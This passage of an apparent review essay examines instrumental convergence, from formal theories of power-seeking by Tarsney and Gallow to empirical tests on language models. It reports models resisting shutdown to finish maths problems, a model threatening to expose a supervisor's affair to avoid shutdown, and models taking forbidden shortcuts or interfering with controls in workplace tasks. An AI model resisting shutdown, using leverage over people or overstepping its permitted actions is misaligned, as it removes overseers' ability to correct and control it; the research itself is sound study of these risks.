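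An agent's power in a situation depends on the set of lotteries it can get by following different strategies, including strategies that choose at random. The agent has more power when the range of lotteries is wider, and Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways. In the table, S and T are two situations.

| Definition | S gives more power than T if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | S offers every lottery that T does, and others too | Strict |
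| Interiority | S offers every lottery that T does, and every small change to it in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once some of the outcomes in T have changed places | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once some of the outcomes in T have changed places | Strict |

For example, suppose there are three outcomes, red, green and blue, and T offers only a lottery that gives red with probability 1/2, green with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 1/6.

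In the first case, inclusion, S offers this lottery and also red for certain. An agent that prefers red to the lottery chooses S. Any other agent can get the lottery whether or not it chooses S, so it chooses at random. S is therefore the more likely choice, but not a certain one.

To illustrate interiority, suppose that S lets the agent start from the lottery in T and move 0.05 of the probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three colours can gain by moving probability from its worst outcome to its best, so it chooses S.

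Permuted inclusion is meant to capture the idea that power shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. In Tarsney's example, S offers two lotteries. One gives green 1/2, red 1/3 and blue 1/6, which is T's lottery with red and green swapped. The other gives green 2/3, red 1/6 and blue 1/6. S has more lotteries than T, but a random agent chooses S only half the time, when it prefers green to red. The extra lottery doesn't raise this share because it is useful only to agents that would have chosen S without it.

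Suppose S offers the swapped lottery and also lets the agent move 0.05 of the probability in any direction, as permuted interiority requires. Agents that prefer green to red still choose S, and so do some that slightly prefer red. For example, if red has utility 0.6, green 0.5 and blue 0, T is worth 0.467. The swapped lottery is worth 0.45, but moving 0.05 from blue to red raises this to 0.48. An agent that cares only about red still chooses T. The agent is therefore more likely to choose S than T, but not certain to.

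Tarsney quotes Gallow's remark that some definitions of power make its usefulness uninteresting, and agrees that the results about inclusion and interiority are elementary. He defends them partly because they imply that an agent would give something up to gain power. For example, the agent with utilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 would accept a risk of up to 6% of ending with blue to be able to adjust the lottery in T.

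They also cover several of the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available. A surviving agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and can get others as well. Free information never removes a lottery from an agent's options, a result closely related to Good's theorem. Money, energy and computing power widen the range of available lotteries in every direction if they help with every possible goal, though Tarsney admits that this involves considerable idealisation.

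Tarsney accepts that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that inclusion or interiority can rank. Someone who takes a powerful job, for example, gives up other things she could have done, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's.

### Why no complete ranking exists

Tarsney proves that no measure of power that ranks every pair of situations can be even weakly convergent while also being right about which option is more likely whenever it ranks one above another. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can remove any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

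| Agent | Expected utility of removing one outcome | Expected utility of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Has one bad outcome (utilities 1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Has one good outcome (utilities 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent with one bad outcome wants to remove it, while an agent with one good outcome wants to make it as likely as possible. Some distributions that satisfy Tarsney's conditions put nearly all their probability close to the first kind of agent, so an agent drawn at random from them is almost certain to remove an outcome. Others put it close to the second kind, so a random agent is almost certain to raise an outcome's probability instead. No ranking of the two behaviours, including a tie, is therefore correct for every distribution that satisfies the conditions.

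Tarsney considers a measure that looks reasonable. It takes the highest probability that the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes and averages these across all the sets. In the example, the average is 31/48 in both situations, so the measure rates them as equal, although the agent may be almost certain to choose one of them.

With four outcomes, the agent prefers removing one outcome to making one more likely whenever its two middle utilities add up to more than its best and worst together. This is typical of agents that are easy to please, meaning they find most outcomes nearly as good as the best. Agents that are hard to please prefer to make one outcome more likely. Predicting the choice therefore requires some knowledge of the agent's goals.

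### Near-absolute power

The difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation can be better for an expected utility maximiser, since it can pick its favourite outcome. Complete certainty is unrealistic, but near-certainty is almost as good, because a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in expected utility.

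Suppose that an agent had near-absolute power and could give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. For the agent with one good outcome, expected utility would be 0.97, far more than it could get by removing or raising an outcome. For the agent with one bad outcome, it would be 0.99, only 0.01 less than if the agent removed its bad outcome.

Trying to get it is riskier. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the agent with a utility of 0, and the alternative to trying is to raise one outcome to 1/2. The agent with one good outcome should then try if its chance of success is above about 52%, and the agent with one bad outcome only if its chance is above about 84%. If the second agent could remove the bad outcome instead, it should never try.

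Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for predicting what machines will do if they have a good chance of near-absolute power than if they are in a world like the present one. Even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power, and those who seek power run great risks and give up things such as a quiet private life.

An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but would each go along with anything the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. If they wanted different pizzas and insisted on them, one could have the power to get her choice only if the others couldn't stop her. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would mean disempowering others, so his theorems support at most the claim that Thorstad calls Goal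 Pursuit.

### What divides Gallow and Tarsney

Gallow and Tarsney both find that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose an option if it leads to more choices, and neither thinks this shows that machines would cause a catastrophe. Their positions are closer than their descriptions of the thesis suggest. Gallow calls it mostly false, though with some "grains of truth", and Tarsney defends what he calls a "non-trivial grain of truth" in it.

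Tarsney and Gallow disagree most about what counts as the same outcome. Suppose an agent can take a resource or leave it. If it leaves the resource, it gets the earlier lottery over red, green and blue. If it takes the resource, it gets the same lottery but can move 0.05 of the probability from any colour to any other. On Tarsney's assumptions, the agent takes the resource with probability 1. Gallow also distinguishes worlds by whether the agent took the resource, so red with the resource and red without it are different worlds with independent values. If these values come from the same normal distribution, the agent takes the resource with a probability of only about 54%. If the resource instead let the agent choose any colour for certain, the probability would be about 81%.

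Gallow prefers his kind of world because a real agent may care about what it does as well as what it gets. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn people into raw material. But lost time means fewer digits, so a description of the outcomes can include it without recording the act separately. His assumption that the values are independent is also stronger than his reason supports. Under it, red with the resource and red without it are no more alike in value than red and blue, but an agent that mainly cares about colour would find the two reds about equally good. For goals like paperclips or digits of pi, Tarsney's model seems closer to the truth.

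It can mislead for agents with scruples. Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank isn't that he would end up with the wrong amount of money. Tarsney leaves preferences about the agent's own actions out of his theorems, and thinks that allowing them would rule out absolute convergence. He adds that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it, so the weaker kinds of convergence might still hold. The 54% in the example fits this suggestion.

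Gallow and Tarsney also make different assumptions about the distribution of goals. Gallow assumes that values are equally likely to fall above and below μ, which makes agents that are easy to please as common as agents that are hard to please. Under this condition, an agent choosing between removing one of four outcomes and raising one has a probability of exactly 1/2 of choosing each. Tarsney doesn't assume this balance, so he has no answer in this case. Gallow's condition yields more predictions, but it is a substantial assumption about goals one claims to know nothing about.

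Gallow and Tarsney judge the size of a bias differently. Gallow stresses that a machine can be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either. In response to worries about exact figures, Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but his theorems don't show that a machine has a 50% chance of seeking power when doing so would require a large sacrifice and would probably fail. He says that this probability would be the most interesting one to calculate, and that calculating it requires well-motivated assumptions about where the machine's utility function comes from.

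Thorstad draws a similar lesson from Gallow's results, and asks what those assumptions would have to be. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would have the wrong goals, but nobody would expect it to take over the world. To support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a system would have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or want something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm. Thorstad acknowledges cases where training produced the wrong goal, such as an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He thinks none comes close to showing a large enough error, and notes that many involved very simple systems. Gallow concludes that understanding the dangers of superintelligence will take careful empirical work on what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

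## Tests on language models, 2025–2026

Language models learn to continue text, and further training turns them into chatbots and assistants that can carry out tasks. Nobody writes a utility function into them, but researchers have tested whether the models' choices fit one, and whether the models pursue subgoals that nobody asked for.

### Fitting a utility function to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. The pairs came from a list of 500 short descriptions, including receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% and an asteroid devastating the Earth. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models without a clear preference always give the same letter. Averaging over both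 orders records those answers as an even split.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

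where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z. Suppose both variances are 0.5. If the mean of x is higher by 1, the model picks x 84% of the time, and if it is higher by only 0.1, 54% of the time.

The means and variances were fitted to some of each model's answers and tested on others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Circular preferences also became rarer with size, and appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes for the largest models. A model that chose at random between each pair of outcomes would have circular preferences in a quarter of the sets.

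An agent can rank outcomes consistently and still not maximise expected utility, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and found a smaller gap in more capable models. The method did not guarantee this result, because it derived utilities from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived theirs from choices between gambles.

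Twenty further scenarios tested whether models value some things as means to an end. Each had two starting points and two endings. If the good ending has a probability of 0.7 from one starting point and 0.2 from the other, and the endings have utilities of 10 and 0, a model that values the starting points only for where they lead should give them utilities of 7 and 2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when Mazeika and colleagues used unrealistic probabilities, in which, for example, working hard made a promotion less likely. This may be because the models value hard work for its results, but they may also be repeating the praise of hard work in their training text without considering what it leads to.

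Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, which resembles Omohundro's prediction that agents protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

### When a model may decline to choose

*Utility Engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports an experiment on the same model that casts doubt on this finding. GPT-4o's answers produced a ranking of countries when it had to favour one country in each pair, but it answered "No preference" for every pair when that option was available.

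*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes tests in which 24 models could choose an option or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these two neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

A dramatic exchange rate can come from a weak tendency. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve

U(N) = a × ln N + b

to the utility of N lives. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. Ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life, because 0.1 × ln 10 is 0.23. But with the variances of 0.5 used earlier, a model choosing between equal numbers of lives would favour Japan only 59% of the time. A tendency that slight could easily vanish once the model may decline to choose.

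To check whether their results depended on wording, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions among software records. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it changed little. The answers are fairly stable under rewording, but shift when the experimenter changes which answers are allowed. The neutral answers aren't decisive either, because a model may have learned to say that all lives are equal and still treat them unequally in a task.

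Forced choices also can't show that a model's preferences are complete. An even split between A and B may mean indifference, or a gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues treat it as indifference. To test for a gap, they would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the split stayed even.

Their most useful test for predicting behaviour replaced the two-option format with open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. They checked whether the model's answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was just over 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore help predict what a model will say in a new setting, but they leave many of its choices unexplained.

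### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of prediction into a general measure. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure compares the accuracy of predictions based on a utility function with that of random guessing.

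In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. It can see where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To allow for mistakes, the predictor gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action)

A β of 0 gives random behaviour, and a very high β gives nearly perfect choices. MacDermott and colleagues use the β that predicts best, which here gives the correct move a probability of 0.8. The predictor's average log probability for the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

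| Behaviour of the mouse | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always moves left, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The last row scores as high as the first because avoiding the cheese every time is just as unlikely to happen by chance. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, and an agent always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions because each one adds evidence.

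The mouse that always moves left scores 0.69 for a different goal, being on the left. It would get the same score if its legs were wired to turn left. When MacDermott and colleagues don't know the utility function, they search a set of candidates for the one that best predicts behaviour, so the result depends on which candidates they include. A high score supports predictions in similar situations, but someone would have to put an obstacle in the mouse's way to find out whether it would take a detour to reach the left square.

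### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, find its way across a grid to a goal square, one move at a time. The model received a text map of the whole grid. In some grids a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, while in others the key had no use.

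| Grid | Runs in which the model took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 100% | 100% |
| No door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |

An ideal agent that only wants to reach the goal would fetch the key when the door is locked, but never go out of its way for a useless one. The model mostly fits this, since removing the door cut the rate at which it picked up the key from 100% to 17%. But 75% of its wrong moves in the grid without a door were towards the key. In the grid with two paths, an ideal agent would have no reason to prefer either, so taking the key wasn't in itself a mistake. If we treat this as a single choice between the paths, the 67.3% rate of taking the key scores only 0.06 out of a possible 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for the goal of collecting keys.

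Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its given goal. The same association may have helped the model when the door was locked, so a perfect record of fetching needed keys is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. The experiment is informative because it also includes grids with useless keys.

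Poor choices can also come from false beliefs. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate program to reconstruct the model's map of the grid (its own position, the walls and the goal) from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. This figure is approximate because the reconstructions were rough. Still, an observer who assumed that the model represented the grid correctly would probably underestimate how consistently it pursued its goal.

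### Scenarios about shutdown, copying and deception

InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that He and colleagues published in 2025, tests for behaviour closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Its six kinds of task cover avoiding shutdown, breaking into computers, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and strategically appearing to share people's aims. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a case.

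In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran these tasks on 16 successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to find out whether reinforcement learning makes such reasoning more common. The model's reinforcement learning included rewards for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding.

| Stage of training | Cases out of 76 | Share |
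|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 | 46.1% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

More reinforcement learning therefore didn't steadily increase the behaviour. A larger model in the same family also scored lower at the end of training (22.4%) than after the first stage (35.5%). Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the pattern came from the tone of the tasks, since 41 of the 76 use overtly harmful language. Tone and two other features of the wording explained only about 15% of the variation in scores.

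The judging is a more serious weakness. GPT-4o was the main judge, and a second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with it on 68.75% of answers on average. At the peak, they agreed on only 55%. GPT-4o marked 46% of those answers as cases, so a second judge that marked answers at random would have agreed with it on 46% to 54% of them. The height of the peak is therefore very uncertain. Agreement rose to 88% for the final version, but GPT-4o marked only 9 answers there, so a judge that marked none would have agreed with it just as often.

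Alparslan and colleagues also limited the length of the answers. If later versions reasoned for longer, the limit may have cut off some of their answers before they contained anything for the judge to mark. The researchers acknowledge that an answer describing a reason to avoid shutdown doesn't establish that the model has the goal of avoiding it.

### Models that expect to be shut down

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, in which finishing a task conflicted with being shut down. Thirteen models worked through a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's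 o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the user added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the original instructions were unclear. In their version of the experiment, three models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. Telling the models that a newer system would replace them did not make them resist again. The models also complied in every run if the request came after they had finished the problems.

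That last result would be surprising if the models valued survival as a final goal, since shutdown ends a run whether or not the problems are finished. It is consistent with models staying on to complete the task. The reply is therefore compatible with instrumental goals. A model may have put the maths first because its instructions were unclear, then resisted shutdown because staying on helped it finish. Alternatively, it may have mistaken the warning for part of the puzzle and thought the user wanted it bypassed.

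Thorstad accepts that the experiment provides some evidence of resistance, but points out that nothing harmful depended on the maths problems and that most of the resistance after clearer instructions came from Grok 4. The experiment is also a limited test of instrumental convergence, because all thirteen models had the same task. Even if every model had resisted in every run, this would have shown that one goal can make a model resist shutdown, not that most goals would.

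In a different test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In such a scenario, a model may be acting out a story rather than showing what it would do in real use.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid unclear instructions and dramatic scenarios. They gave ten models seven tasks that an assistant might do for a company, such as submitting a computing job before a deadline or finishing an analysis before a machine shuts down. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's resources. They ran eight versions of each task three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs.

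Models took the shortcut or otherwise interfered with controls in 86 runs (5.1%). Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. Their rate was about 17%, compared with 2% for the other eight models. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that Hopman and colleagues also found low rates in realistic settings, and that those rates were very sensitive to wording that encouraged a model to act independently.

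Telling a model that success was critical had no large effect. Blocking the official procedure, so that a model could complete the task only by taking the forbidden shortcut, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary version of the task (33 more cases in 210 runs).

A simple expected utility model predicts an increase of this kind. Suppose success is worth 1, breaking the rule costs c, the shortcut always works, and the official procedure works with probability p. The agent takes the shortcut when

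1 − c > p

If p is 0.9, only an agent with c below 0.1 breaks the rule. If the official procedure is blocked, p is 0 and any agent with c below 1 breaks it. On this account, the models that still refused gave the rule more weight than the task. Another explanation, which assumes less calculation, is that some models tried whatever was left after every permitted method had failed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use their label only to describe what a model did, and don't claim to know why.

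The benchmark covers more goals than the shutdown experiment, and its results differ sharply between tasks, with three of the seven accounting for 73 of the 86 cases. Each task has its own shortcut as well as its own goal, so either could explain the difference. An experimenter could measure convergence directly by offering the same means, such as staying in operation, to models with many different goals and counting how many pursue it. The goals would include some that this means does not help achieve.
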